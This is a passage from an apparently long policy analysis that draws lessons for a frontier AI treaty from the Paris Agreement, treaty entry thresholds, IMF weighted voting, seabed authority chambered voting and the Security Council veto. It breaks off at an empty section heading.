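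The Paris Agreement's quick entry into force owed more to its terms than to its threshold. Under Kyoto, governments negotiated each country's limit and wrote the figures into the text. Under Paris, each state sets its own target. It must submit one, report on it and replace it every five years, but it has no legal duty to achieve it, and the committee that oversees compliance cannot punish anyone. A government therefore risked little by joining before its competitors.

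The same design let President Obama avoid the Senate, which had resolved 95 to 0 in 1997 not to accept a climate treaty that bound the United States but set no limits for developing countries. Obama's lawyers argued that he could accept Paris as an executive agreement because it required nothing that existing law and the Senate-approved climate convention did not already allow. In the last hours of the conference, American officials had "shall" changed to "should" in the sentence on developed countries' emission cuts, since a binding target would probably have needed the Senate's approval.

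A US president could join or leave the Paris Agreement by acting alone. Donald Trump won the 2016 election four days after the agreement entered into force, and he announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave. Under the exit clause, a state could give notice only three years after the agreement entered into force and then had to wait another year, so the United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after the next election. President Biden rejoined on his first day in office, with effect from 19 February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025. The three-year period had passed, so only the one year's notice applied, and the United States left again on 27 January 2026.

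No other state followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement either time, and the agreement stayed in force. The United States lost its vote at Paris meetings but faced no other penalty. A third entry may be harder because the withdrawals of January 2026 extended to the climate convention itself, and only parties to the convention can belong to Paris.

### What a strict threshold buys and costs

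A strict threshold protects the states that join early, because the treaty binds none of them until every essential state has joined. But it also gives each essential state a veto, which it can use for reasons unrelated to the treaty or to win concessions. Even a percentage threshold can create a veto once one large state has dropped out, as happened with Kyoto.

How much the protection is worth depends on what the treaty restricts. Paris restricted almost nothing, so its early members hardly needed protection. A limit on training frontier AI would be closer to the test ban, since a state that stopped while its rival carried on could lose an advantage it might never recover. The United States and China would probably each insist on the other's ratification, but the drafters need not also name dozens of other states, as the test ban did. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by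 only three named states, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, and any forty others. It entered into force in 1970, less than two years after opening for signature. Alternatively, an AI treaty could require ratification by states that together hold a set share of the world's AI computing power, as Kyoto did with emissions.

Drafters can soften a strict rule in three ways, all far easier to include in the original treaty than to add afterwards.

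A waiver clause lets a treaty take effect among the states that have ratified it without waiting for the rest. The 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America required ratification by every state in the region, but allowed each state to waive that condition for itself. Most did and were bound within a few years. Brazil and Chile ratified without waiving it and were not bound until 1994. Each state could choose whether to risk being bound before its neighbours, and no state could hold up the others.

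The test ban has no such clause. Carlson argues that the ratifying states could still agree, by a protocol or a resolution, to drop the requirement that every listed state ratify and declare the treaty in force among themselves. All of them would have to consent, since the others cannot force a state into obligations on terms it did not ratify. Carlson thought this unrealistic in 2019, and doubted that the ratifiers would want to start without the United States, given its importance to the ban's purpose and budget. The case for doing so is weaker now because only two of the nine nuclear-armed states, Britain and France, are still among the ratifiers.

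**Provisional application** means that states apply a treaty, or part of it, as binding before it enters into force. The Vienna Convention allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states otherwise agree to it. The strongest precedent is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governed much of world trade for 47 years without formally entering into force. Johnson reports that Canadian and Dutch diplomats discussed the idea during the test ban talks as a way to keep any single state from having a de facto veto.

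Johnson and Carlson disagree about how much support provisional application of the test ban would need. Johnson thinks that most of the ratifiers would be enough, with the rest free to opt out. Carlson wants consensus for applying the whole treaty, to avoid splitting the members into two groups, and sees better prospects in having willing states apply only the basic promise not to test. Neither version would bind the states that matter most, because provisional application binds only those that accept it. Unless the states have agreed otherwise, any of them can also end it for itself by notifying the others that it does not intend to join the treaty. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which was also applied provisionally, lasted because the United States and the other main trading countries applied it from the beginning.

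**Staged entry** sets different thresholds for different obligations. The test ban works something like this: monitoring began with the signatories, but the prohibition and inspections cannot take effect until all 44 required states ratify. An AI treaty could stage its obligations deliberately. Incident reporting, shared testing methods and inspector training could begin after about ten ratifications, and limits on training AI models could apply once both the United States and China had ratified. The second stage might never come, but the first could start without either country. If Washington and Beijing did agree on limits, inspectors would already be trained to check compliance.

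## Votes weighted by money: the International Monetary Fund

An entry-into-force threshold can assure a great power that its rivals will be bound when it is, but it doesn't determine how much influence that power will have over the members' later decisions. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that cannot meet their foreign payments, gives its members votes roughly in proportion to the money they pay in. The United States has been the largest shareholder since the Fund began in 1945 and has never left. China, now the world's second-largest economy, has about 6% of the votes.

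### How a member's votes add up

Each of the 191 members has a quota, a sum it must pay into the Fund. The IMF counts quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), its own unit of account, worth about $1.34 each. A member receives one vote for every SDR 100,000 of quota, plus the same number of "basic votes" as every other member.

Ethiopia's quota of SDR 300.7 million gives it 3,007 votes. Its total is 4,459, according to *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (Yaregal, 2026), so the other 1,452 are basic votes. These make up about a third of Ethiopia's total but less than 0.2% of the American total of about 831,000. Basic votes therefore raise small members' voting shares a little and barely reduce those of large members. The United States, for example, has 17.42% of quotas and 16.49% of votes.

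The founders gave each member 250 basic votes, which together made up about 11% of all votes at the time. They did not link that number to quotas, so the basic votes' share fell to about 2% as quotas grew. In 2008, members agreed to increase the number of basic votes and fix their share at 5.502% of all votes.

A formula, also agreed in 2008, guides the size of quotas:

calculated quota share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

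Each term is the member's share of the world total. Forethought describes what each one measures. GDP blends output at market exchange rates (60%) with output at purchasing-power parity (40%), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Openness is the sum of a country's current payments and receipts with the rest of the world. Variability measures how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate, and reserves are its holdings of foreign currency and gold. The exponent narrows the gaps slightly, so a country twenty times larger than another on every measure gets about seventeen times the quota. The results are then scaled to total 100%.

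The quota formula is only advisory. Members negotiate the actual quotas, an 85% majority must approve any change, and no member's quota can change without its consent. A quota determines how much a member pays in, how many votes it has, how much it can normally borrow, and its share of any new SDRs. A government that wants more votes must therefore contribute more money, and one that gives up votes can normally borrow less.

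### The Executive Board and its unspoken votes

Formally, all power belongs to a Board of Governors, usually finance ministers or central bank heads, which normally meets once a year. It delegates most decisions to an Executive Board that meets several times a week. The Executive Board had 24 directors for three decades and has had 25 since late 2024, when sub-Saharan Africa gained a third seat. The largest members, including the United States, Japan, China, Germany, France and Britain, each have their own director. The other members form groups that each share a director. Ethiopia is in a group with 16 other African countries, and their director casts 1.40% of the votes.

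A director must cast the group's votes as a single block, so if Ethiopia disagrees with its sixteen partners, its 4,459 votes go to the side it opposes.

Directors rarely vote formally. The chair, who is the IMF's managing director, listens to the discussion and judges which position has the support of directors with enough votes to carry it. Directors on the losing side can also add up the votes, so they usually bargain for changes. This differs from consensus in a body with equal votes, where one small state can hold out. Critics at the Washington think tank CEPR argue that the IMF's consensus hides American control. They call the US Treasury the main power over decisions on poorer borrowing countries, and note that members of the OECD, almost all of them rich, have more than 63% of the votes, which is enough to win any ordinary decision without votes from Africa, China or India.

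### Half, 70% and 85%

| Decision | Share of votes needed | Can the United States block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Most ordinary decisions, including loans | More than half of votes cast | No |
| Some financial matters, such as the interest rate charged to borrowers; suspending a member's votes | 70% of all votes | No, it needs allies with about 13.5% more |
| Changing quotas, amending the IMF's founding articles, issuing SDRs, expelling a member | 85% of all votes | Yes |

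The United States holds 16.49% of the votes, which leaves the other members with 83.51%, so it can veto any decision that requires 85%. This veto follows from its share of the votes and is not granted by any clause of the articles. No other member can block an 85% decision alone.

The same weighted votes decide penalties. A member that breaks its obligations first loses access to loans, then its votes, and finally its membership. The Fund suspended the votes of Sudan in 1993, Zaire in 1994 and Zimbabwe in 2003, all of which had fallen far behind on repayments, and it expelled Czechoslovakia in 1954 for withholding economic data. The United States could veto its own expulsion, and with a few allies it could also defeat a suspension. Any member can leave by giving written notice, and the withdrawal takes effect on the day the Fund receives it.

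### Voting weight and voting power

The United States has more influence over the IMF's ordinary decisions than its 16.49% of the votes suggests. The economist Dennis Leech found in 2002 that the United States had far more voting power than its share of the votes. Petróczy, reviewing that work, adds that the US voting power index falls steeply as the required majority rises, more than any other member's.

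The Banzhaf index assumes that each member is equally likely to vote yes or no. On that assumption, the yes votes of the 190 members other than the United States average half of their combined 83.5%, or about 41.8%. The United States decides a simple-majority vote whenever those yes votes total between 33.5% and 50%, and 41.8% is the middle of that range. On current shares this happens in roughly three-quarters of cases. Japan, the next largest member with about 6.1% of the votes, is decisive in about one case in six. The United States has 2.7 times Japan's votes but more than four times its chance of deciding the result, and its share of total voting power under the index is roughly 24%.

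At an 85% threshold, no decision can pass without the United States, but the United States can pass one only if members with about 82% of the remaining votes agree. If members voted at random, this would almost never happen. Other members' votes also become hard to replace, so voting power is spread more evenly.

A high threshold therefore lets the United States reliably block changes but greatly reduces its power to bring them about. Groups of countries can also block changes. Based on the quota shares listed in the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), Germany, France, Britain and Spain together have about 15.3% of the votes, just enough to block a change, while Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa have about 14%, just too few. Leech concluded that the 85% rule severely limits the Fund's ability to act, and the history of quota reform supports this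 conclusion.

### How the United States kept its veto

The IMF came out of a conference of 44 governments at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944. Britain and the United States had each drafted a plan, and the Fund resembled the American one. The United States was the only country with large sums to lend after the war. Its quota was $2.75 billion of the $8.8 billion agreed at the conference, and its voting power was tied to that quota.

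At first, amending the articles took 80% of the votes, and the American share was well above the 20% needed to block. As other economies recovered, that share fell to about a fifth. An amendment that took effect in 1978 raised the threshold to 85%, so the United States kept its veto with a smaller share of the votes. Lowering the threshold again would also require 85%.

### The 2010 reform and the review still pending

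In December 2010, the Board of Governors agreed to double quotas and shift about six percentage points of quota share to fast-growing economies. China would rise to third place, and India and Brazil would join Russia among the ten largest members. An accompanying change to the articles needed acceptance by three-fifths of the members, holding 85% of the votes. The United States then held 16.75%, so the package could not take effect without its acceptance (Congressional Research Service, *IMF Reforms*, 2014).

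The Obama administration had negotiated the reform, but Congress did not approve it for five years. The reform would not raise the total US commitment to the Fund, because money would move from a backup credit line into the US quota, and it would lower the US voting share only slightly. According to the Congressional Research Service (2015), opponents doubted that emerging economies supported the Fund's existing norms and values. Congress approved the reform in December 2015 and in return demanded that the Fund tighten its rules on very large loans. The reform took effect on 26 January 2016. Until then, the old voting shares stayed in force, and the United States lost nothing by waiting.

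The next increase is following a similar course. In December 2023, the governors approved a 50% rise in every member's quota under the 16th General Review of Quotas. The rise leaves each member's share unchanged, but it takes effect only if members with 85% of quotas consent. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of quotas had consented, but the United States had not. If every other member consented, the total would be only about 82.6%.

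The Executive Board can extend the proposal's deadline by a simple majority and has done so repeatedly, most recently in May 2026, when it moved the deadline to 15 November. The proposal therefore remains pending. In October, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the administration was still working to secure approval from Congress and that the Fund already had enough resources, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*. Temporary loans from members are covering the gap, which makes delay less harmful for everyone and reduces the pressure on Congress.

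Any change in shares has to wait for the 17th review, due to end in 2028. The Fund's steering committee had promised options for new shares by June 2025, but it then postponed the work to spring 2026 and reduced it to a set of principles (Bretton Woods Project, *IMFC statement reflects IMF's scramble to reshape the international order*, 2025). Under those principles, which the IMF (2026) published in April, members commit to developing a new formula and to better reflecting countries' positions in the world economy. Members should also avoid "excessive change" in any country's share in a single review.

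### China's share and the bank it founded

China has about 6.1% of the votes and produces about 17% of world output at market exchange rates, or a fifth at purchasing-power parity. Japan has slightly more votes than China, though its economy is less than a quarter the size at market rates. Emerging and developing economies together produce 60% of world output but have 40% of the votes, according to Boston University's *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*.

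Whether the United States would lose its veto if quotas followed the economy depends on how one measures output. At purchasing-power parity, the American share of the world economy has fallen to just under 15%, so the United States would lose the veto. At market rates its share is about 26%. Using the quota formula's blend of the two measures, it would have about 21%, more than its present quota. European countries and Japan, whose quotas exceed their share of output, would lose more.

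If its quota matched its share of blended GDP, China would have about 17% of the votes, enough for a veto, and the United States would no longer be the only member with one. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, list American and Japanese reluctance to increase China's role among the main obstacles. Western officials say that there is no consensus on new shares and that China lacks transparency, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *China's funding of development institutions is up sharply*.

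China responded by staying in the Fund while also creating a new institution outside it. In October 2013, while the 2010 reform awaited approval by Congress, Xi Jinping proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB). The Obama administration discouraged its allies from joining, but Britain applied in March 2015, and Germany, France and Italry followed within days. The bank opened in Beijing in January 2016 with 57 founding members, ten days before the IMF reform took effect. It now has more than 100 members, but the United States and Japan are not among them.

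The new bank kept weighted voting but changed who benefited from it. Votes depend mainly on capital subscribed, and China has about 26% of them, compared with around 3% for Britain and around 1% for the Netherlands. Major decisions, such as raising capital, amending the charter, choosing the president or suspending a member, require the support of two-thirds of the members, holding at least three-quarters of the votes. China can therefore block any of them alone, as the United States can at the IMF, where the threshold is 85%.

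It is hard to tell how much the stalled reform contributed to China's decision to found the AIIB. China also had large reserves to invest and construction companies looking for contracts, so it might have founded a bank anyway. The AIIB does not replace the IMF, since it finances roads and power plants and does not rescue governments in a currency crisis. But the delay gave Beijing a good argument for a new institution, and the fact that American allies joined suggests that they were persuaded by that argument or by the prospect of business.

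### Whether the bargain was worth it

The best recent evidence in favour of the IMF's voting rule is that the Trump administration stayed in the Fund when it left dozens of other international bodies. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* attributes much of the Fund's appeal to the American veto and share of the votes. But the administration may also have stayed because the Fund stabilises economies that matter to American banks and exporters. Keeping Washington in has also involved concessions beyond its formal voting power, none of which required an 85% majority. The IMF folded its climate and gender units into a broader department, which the Treasury welcomed, and appointed Bessent's former chief of staff to its second-highest post.

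The argument against the rule is that weights can stay in force long after they are agreed, and the members who gain from old weights can block new ones. The IMF last agreed to change the relative size of members' quotas more than fifteen years ago. The problem could be worse in an AI treaty, because if votes followed computing power or contributions, the shares might be badly out of date within a few years.

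The problem at the IMF is less weighted voting itself than the rule that the old shares continue when members cannot agree on new ones. Drafters of an AI treaty could reverse this default by having the secretariat recalculate the shares every year or two from a formula in the treaty, unless a special majority votes to stop the change. The Council of the European Union similarly updates the population figures behind its double majority each year. However, if the formula measured computing power, any member could gain votes by building more data centres. A state that expects to decline would also have to accept in advance that it may lose its veto, something the United States has avoided doing at the IMF since 1945.

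## Voting rules rewritten to bring in the United States: the seabed authority

The IMF gave the United States a blocking share of the votes from the start. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea offered it one vote among more than 150 in an assembly on deep-sea mining, and the Reagan administration refused to sign. In 1994, the other governments rewrote the voting rules to answer American objections. Most industrial countries then joined. The United States still has not ratified the convention, and its government is now considering applications from companies that want to mine the deep seabed under American law alone.

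### What the 1982 Convention set up

Most of the Convention deals with shipping, coastal waters, fishing and pollution. Part XI covers minerals on the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, which the Convention treats as "the common heritage of mankind". Mining interest centers on polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock on the deep ocean floor that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Part XI created the International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, to license mining and share out the proceeds. Every state that joins the Convention becomes a member of the Authority. Part XI also planned for the Authority to have its own mining company, the Enterprise, which members would help finance.

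The United Nations' *Part XI. Section 4* made an Assembly the Authority's "supreme organ". Each member had one vote, and substantive decisions required a two-thirds majority. The Assembly elected a Council of 36 members to run the Authority. Four seats went to large consumers of the minerals, four to the largest investors in seabed mining, four to exporters of the minerals, six to developing states with special interests, and eighteen to states chosen by region.

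Each Council member also had one vote. Some decisions required a two-thirds majority, more sensitive ones required three-quarters, and a few, including the adoption of mining rules, required consensus. With all 36 members voting, 13 could block a two-thirds decision and ten could block a three-quarters decision. One consumer seat was reserved for the largest consumer, so the United States could probably count on a place, but on most subjects it would have needed at least nine allies to block a decision. Negotiators had discussed stronger blocking rights, but according to a United Nations record, Iraq and the Soviet Union objected.

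### Why Reagan refused to sign

The conference adopted the Convention on 30 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Israel, Turkey and Venezuela joined the United States in voting against, and most of industrial Western Europe abstained, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Law of the Sea Treaty* (1982). President Reagan noted that the 21 states withholding support produced more than 60% of world output and paid more than 60% of UN contributions.

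Reagan's statement of 9 July accepted most of the Convention, including the rules on navigation, but rejected the seabed part on five grounds (Reagan Library, 1982). He objected that the decision process did not fairly protect American interests and that amendments could bind the United States without its approval. He also objected that the rules would deter mining, that they did not assure qualified miners of access, and that they forced companies to transfer technology and might let "national liberation movements" share the benefits. That December, Malcolm Rifkind, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that Britain also found the seabed provisions unacceptable (Hansard, 1982).

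The Convention still gathered enough ratifications to enter into force on 16 November 1994, but almost all of them came from developing countries. The Authority was about to open with few members able to pay for it or mine the seabed.

### The 1994 Agreement

The UN secretary-general had begun informal talks on the problem in 1990. They led to the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), which overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict and so let governments avoid the Convention's amendment procedure. Any state that ratified the Convention afterwards automatically accepted the Agreement, and states that had already ratified could accept it by a simplified procedure. To enter into force, the Agreement needed the consent of 40 states, including at least seven with early investments in seabed mining, five of them developed. No particular state's consent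 was required, so the United States could not delay it. The Agreement entered into force on 28 July 1996.

The main change was chambered voting in the Council. Members still try for consensus first. If they can't reach it, a decision of substance needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and it fails if a majority in any one chamber opposes it. The consumers, the investors and the exporters each form a chamber of four. The developing states that hold special-interest or regional seats form a single larger chamber. Industrial states with regional seats belong to no chamber, so their votes count only towards the two-thirds. Three states in a small chamber can therefore block a decision that previously took ten or thirteen states to block.

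The Agreement also reserves a consumer seat for the country that had the largest economy on the day the Convention entered into force, if that country wants it. That country is the United States, and the seat will stay reserved for it even if another economy overtakes it.

The Assembly lost much of its independence. It now sets general policy "in collaboration with the Council". It must act on the Council's recommendation on any subject that the Council also handles and on all administrative and financial matters. It can send a recommendation back but cannot substitute its own. Wolfrum (1995), a scholar of international law, observed that the Authority already divided some decisions between an organ that could propose and another that had the final say, and that the Agreement significantly strengthened this approach. The division still mattered in 2024, when Chile asked the Assembly to consider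 a measure on protecting marine habitats. China, Saudi Arabia and the African group replied that the decision belonged to the Council, and Chile withdrew the measure, though its representative believed that most states supported it (The Star's *Opponents of deep sea mining suffer major setback* (2024)).

A new Finance Committee of 15 members decides matters of substance by consensus, and the Assembly and Council must base any decision with budgetary implications on its recommendations. Until the Authority can cover its costs from other income, the five largest contributors each have a seat. Contributions follow the UN's budget scale, under which the United States pays the most. An American member of the committee could therefore hold up spending alone, though the United States would still need allies to block decisions in the Council.

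The Agreement dealt with Reagan's commercial objections by ending compulsory technology transfer, production limits and the members' duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine. It also cancelled a future review conference that could have changed the mining system over a member's objection.

### One decision, chamber by chamber

Suppose the Council wants to create a staff of inspectors for mining ships and cannot reach consensus. If all 36 members vote, the proposal needs 24 votes. If developing states hold 13 of the 18 regional seats, their chamber has 19 members.

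| Group | For | Against | Does it block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Investors | 2 | 2 | No, a tie is not a majority |
| Exporters | 4 | 0 | No |
| Developing states | 18 | 1 | No |
| Industrial states with regional seats | 4 | 1 | Not a chamber |
| **Total** | **29** | **7** | |

The proposal gets 29 votes, five more than it needs, but fails because three of the four consumers oppose it. Under the 1982 rules, a decision on inspectors required a three-quarters majority, or 27 votes, so it would have passed. If one of the three opposing consumers changes sides, the proposal passes by 30 to 6.

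Which other consumers hold seats therefore matters a great deal to the United States. In 2026 China, Italy, Japan and Russia hold them, and Italy has agreed to give up its seat if the United States joins. The United States would then need the support of two of China, Japan and Russia to block a decision through its chamber.

Mining plans follow a reverse voting rule. If the Authority's expert body, the Legal and Technical Commission, recommends a plan, it takes effect unless two-thirds of the Council, including a majority in every chamber, votes to reject it. If the Council makes no decision within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved. If the 29 votes in the table had been cast to reject a plan, it would still have taken effect, because two investors voted the other way and left their chamber without a majority for rejection. The 1982 text also favoured recommended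 plans, but under it miners might have had to compete for a limited number of production permits.

The general rules for commercial mining still need consensus in the Council, so any of its 36 members can delay them. Negotiators are still working on them, and 46 countries now want a moratorium or a pause, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Under the 1994 Agreement, a state whose company plans to mine can demand that the Council finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses that deadline, it must consider a pending application without them. Nauru, a Pacific island state, made that demand in 2021, and the deadline passed in 2023.

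### Who joined, and why the Senate did not agree

Germany joined the Convention in 1994, France, Japan and China in 1996, and Russia and Britain in 1997. The Authority had 130 members by November 1998 and has more than 170 now. The Clinton administration signed the Agreement in 1994 and sent it to the Senate with the Convention. The United States was a provisional member until November 1998, when the time limit for that status ran out, and is now an observer without a vote.

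The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the Convention in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate never voted. The Obama administration tried again in 2012, with support from the Navy and the US Chamber of Commerce (Lobe, *U.S.: Republicans Sink Law of the Sea Ratification for Now*, 2012). Thirty-one Republican senators signed a letter against the treaty. On 16 July, Johnny Isakson, Rob Portman and Kelly Ayotte brought the opposition to 34, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is All Hope LOST for the Law of the Sea Treaty?* That was enough to block the treaty, and the campaign ended without a vote. *Neo Isolationists Scuttle* (2015), a law-journal article critical of the opponents, also blames the administration for waiting more than two years while it concentrated on health care.

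Among the treaty's supporters, Deputy Secretary of State John Negroponte testified in 2007 that the 1994 Agreement had resolved each of Reagan's objections, and Senator Richard Lugar said that Reagan had raised none outside the seabed provisions. *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* (Groves 2007) disputed both claims, citing a June 1982 entry in Reagan's diary that recorded a decision not to sign "even without seabed mining provisions". Reagan's public statement supports Lugar's claim, but the diary suggests that better voting rules might not have persuaded him to sign even in 1982.

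Groves also argued that other members could still amend the treaty over American objections and without the Senate's consent. The first claim is weak because amendments to the seabed rules must pass the Council by consensus, so the United States could block one from its reserved seat. The second is stronger because such an amendment binds all members once three-quarters of them have ratified it, so a president's delegate could let one through that the Senate had never approved.

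The complaint about liberation movements concerned the Palestine Liberation Organization, which Groves thought could still benefit. Rules on sharing mining revenue also need consensus in the Council, so the United States could block payments, though it could not have kept Palestine from joining the Authority, as Palestine has since done. Other opponents said that the treaty would transfer wealth from American energy companies to poorer, landlocked countries (The Washington Times (2012)). The treaty does require members to make payments on oil and gas from the continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles, and the 1994 Agreement did not change that duty.

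The broadest objection was to any international body having power over the oceans. No change to the voting rules could answer it, short of leaving the body with no decisions to make. The United States also lost little by staying out, because it treats the Convention's navigation rules as customary law, and American ships rely on them without ratification. Supporters of ratification replied that customary law is not enough for a mining company, which needs other countries to recognise its claim to a site. The US government acknowledged this in a 2017 notice, which said that an American company's domestic rights "are not secured internationally".

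### Mining outside the system

Congress had passed its own seabed mining law in 1980, as an interim measure until an international system was in place. The law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to explore and mine in international waters. NOAA issued four exploration licences in 1984 and has never issued a mining permit. On 24 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling NOAA to speed up both licences and permits, and in January 2026 the agency began allowing companies to apply for the two together.

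By 18 November 2026, NOAA had accepted applications from five companies as complete, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2026). The most advanced application is from the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, which wants to explore and mine about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific. The area overlaps with sites that two sister companies, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, explore under contract with the Authority. NOAA has postponed its decision on certifying the application from the end of October to mid-December, saying it needed time to read more than 1,600 public comments (The Metals Company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026)). After certification, the application would still need an environmental review and a permit. Conservation groups have sued over NOAA's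 certification of a separate exploration application by the same company, arguing that the agency withheld documents from the public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, says unilateral mining would violate international law. The United States answers that it is not a party to the Convention and may license its own citizens. The Authority has no direct power over a non-member, so it has put pressure on the companies that hold its contracts. In January 2026 it asked 21 contractors whether anything they had done might breach their obligations. All said no, and the two sister companies asked an international tribunal to suspend the inquiry. On 18 July the tribunal ordered the Authority to explain the procedure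 behind the inquiry but let the inquiry continue, according to PINA, a Pacific news agency. The same month, the Council extended the exploration contract of one of the two companies, but several governments stressed that this did not clear the company.

Members have agreed on less about the United States itself. In July 2026 the Assembly considered asking the tribunal for an advisory opinion on several questions, including whether members must refuse to recognise rights to minerals that others take from the seabed. Russia supported the request and China backed it in principle. Many others, including Britain, Australia and Brazil, wanted more work on the questions first, and the Assembly postponed the decision until 2027.

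### Concessions made before ratification

The 1994 concessions won over most of the governments that had stayed out, as well as American administrations of both parties. They did not win over a third of the Senate, which had not negotiated them and had other reasons to object. Diplomats who offer Washington a better voting rule in an AI treaty would face the same problem, because they would negotiate with administration officials but need the Senate's consent.

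The other members also gave the United States its seat and its chamber before it had committed to joining, and they have kept the offer open since. An AI treaty could instead make a reserved seat or a blocking right expire if the state has not ratified by a fixed date. That would give a hesitant government a reason to ratify sooner, though it would not have persuaded the US senators who did not want the seat.

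An outsider also has more freedom in AI than in seabed mining. The Metals Company needs someone to process its nodules and buy the metal. No commercial-scale plant for seabed minerals exists yet, and Wang (2026) testified to a US commission that China's metal industries have ample capacity they could adapt for processing them. Members could therefore raise the cost of mining without the Authority by refusing to handle the nodules. A state that trained a frontier AI system outside a treaty could use it at home without a foreign buyer, so members would have to apply pressure earlier, through the chips and equipment needed to build it.

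## The Security Council veto and the Iran sanctions rule built around it

Members of the seabed authority can put pressure on an outsider only through its companies and its trade. The UN Security Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions on a state, including over a treaty that state never joined. It has rarely been able to impose sanctions on the five states with a veto or their close allies. In 2015 the same five states agreed to a sanctions rule for Iran that their vetoes could not block.

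### How the Council decides and what it can impose

The Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States are permanent, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Article 27 of the UN Charter, reproduced in the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*, requires nine votes for any decision. Procedural decisions, such as whether to hold a meeting, need only those nine votes. Any one permanent member can veto any other decision, though by long practice an abstention does not count as a veto.

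Two Security Council votes on Western Sahara on 30 October 2026 show that a proposal can fail because of a veto or because too few members vote for it. Russia vetoed an American draft that would have closed the UN's peacekeeping mission there in April 2027. Russia's own draft, which would have extended the mission for a year, got three votes in favour, one against and 11 abstentions, so the United States did not need its veto, according to Boston 25 News' *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (2026). With both drafts defeated, the mission's mandate was due to expire the next day, although neither draft had proposed ending it then.

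The Council's strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the Charter. Once the Council finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it can order members to cut trade, financial, transport or diplomatic links with a state (Article 41), and it can authorise force (Article 42). Article 25 obliges all UN members to carry out the Council's decisions. The Charter does not list what counts as a threat, so the Council could treat an illegal AI training run as one.

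Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but mainly in decisions under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement. The requirement does not extend to Chapter VII, so a permanent member accused of breaking a treaty can vote on the sanctions proposed against it.

### Why the permanent members demanded a veto

Any member of the Council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, could block action, and the United States never joined the League. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States agreed at Yalta in February 1945 to limit the veto to the permanent members of the new Security Council. At the San Francisco conference that year, smaller states objected that the rule violated the equality of states and would make the power relations of 1945 permanent. The sponsoring governments replied that the permanent members could not be expected to accept a duty to act because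 of "a decision in which they had not concurred". Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told the objectors that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his copy, as Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) recounts.

The bargain has kept the great powers in the UN. No permanent member has left in 81 years, and the United States stayed even when it withdrew from other international bodies in January 2026. By contrast, Japan, Germany and Italy left the League in the 1930s, and the League expelled the Soviet Union in 1939. But permanent members give up little by staying in the UN, partly because the Council cannot act against them, so their staying is weak evidence that they accept any restraint.

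### What the veto has blocked

| Permanent member | Vetoes, 1946 to 7 April 2026 | Of which since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia (and Soviet Union) | 156 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 27 |
| Britain | 30 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 |

These figures come from The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). Russia has cast at least two more vetoes since then and China at least one. The counts understate the veto's effect, because governments often drop a proposal when they expect a veto.

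Permanent members have used the veto to protect themselves and, more often, their allies. In December 1989, the United States, Britain and France vetoed a draft resolution condemning the American invasion of Panama, and in February 2022 Russia vetoed one on its invasion of Ukraine. Russia has also vetoed 18 drafts on Syria since 2011, ten of them with China, and Security Council Report finds that the United States has used its veto most often on behalf of Israel.

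The UN sanctions on North Korea's nuclear programme are the closest precedent for a treaty that depends on monitoring. Russia and China had supported them, and a panel of experts reported on violations for 14 years. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. Britain accuses Russia of using North Korean missiles in Ukraine, so the panel would have been investigating a state with a veto over it. The veto ended the panel because its mandate ran for a fixed period, but the sanctions stayed in force because they have no end date and lifting them would take a new resolution.

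Supporters of the veto argue that it prevents war between the great powers, since the Council cannot send troops against one of them or its ally. The Korean War comes closest to testing this argument. In June 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council, so the Council could recommend military help for South Korea without a Soviet veto. By the end of the year, American troops under the UN flag were fighting Chinese troops. However, President Truman had ordered air and naval support before that recommendation, so a Soviet veto might have changed little. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia without asking the Council for authorisation, because it expected a veto. The veto reliably keeps the UN from taking sides in a great-power conflict, but there is much less evidence that it prevents one. Nuclear deterrence may explain the absence of such wars just as well.

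### Proposals to limit it

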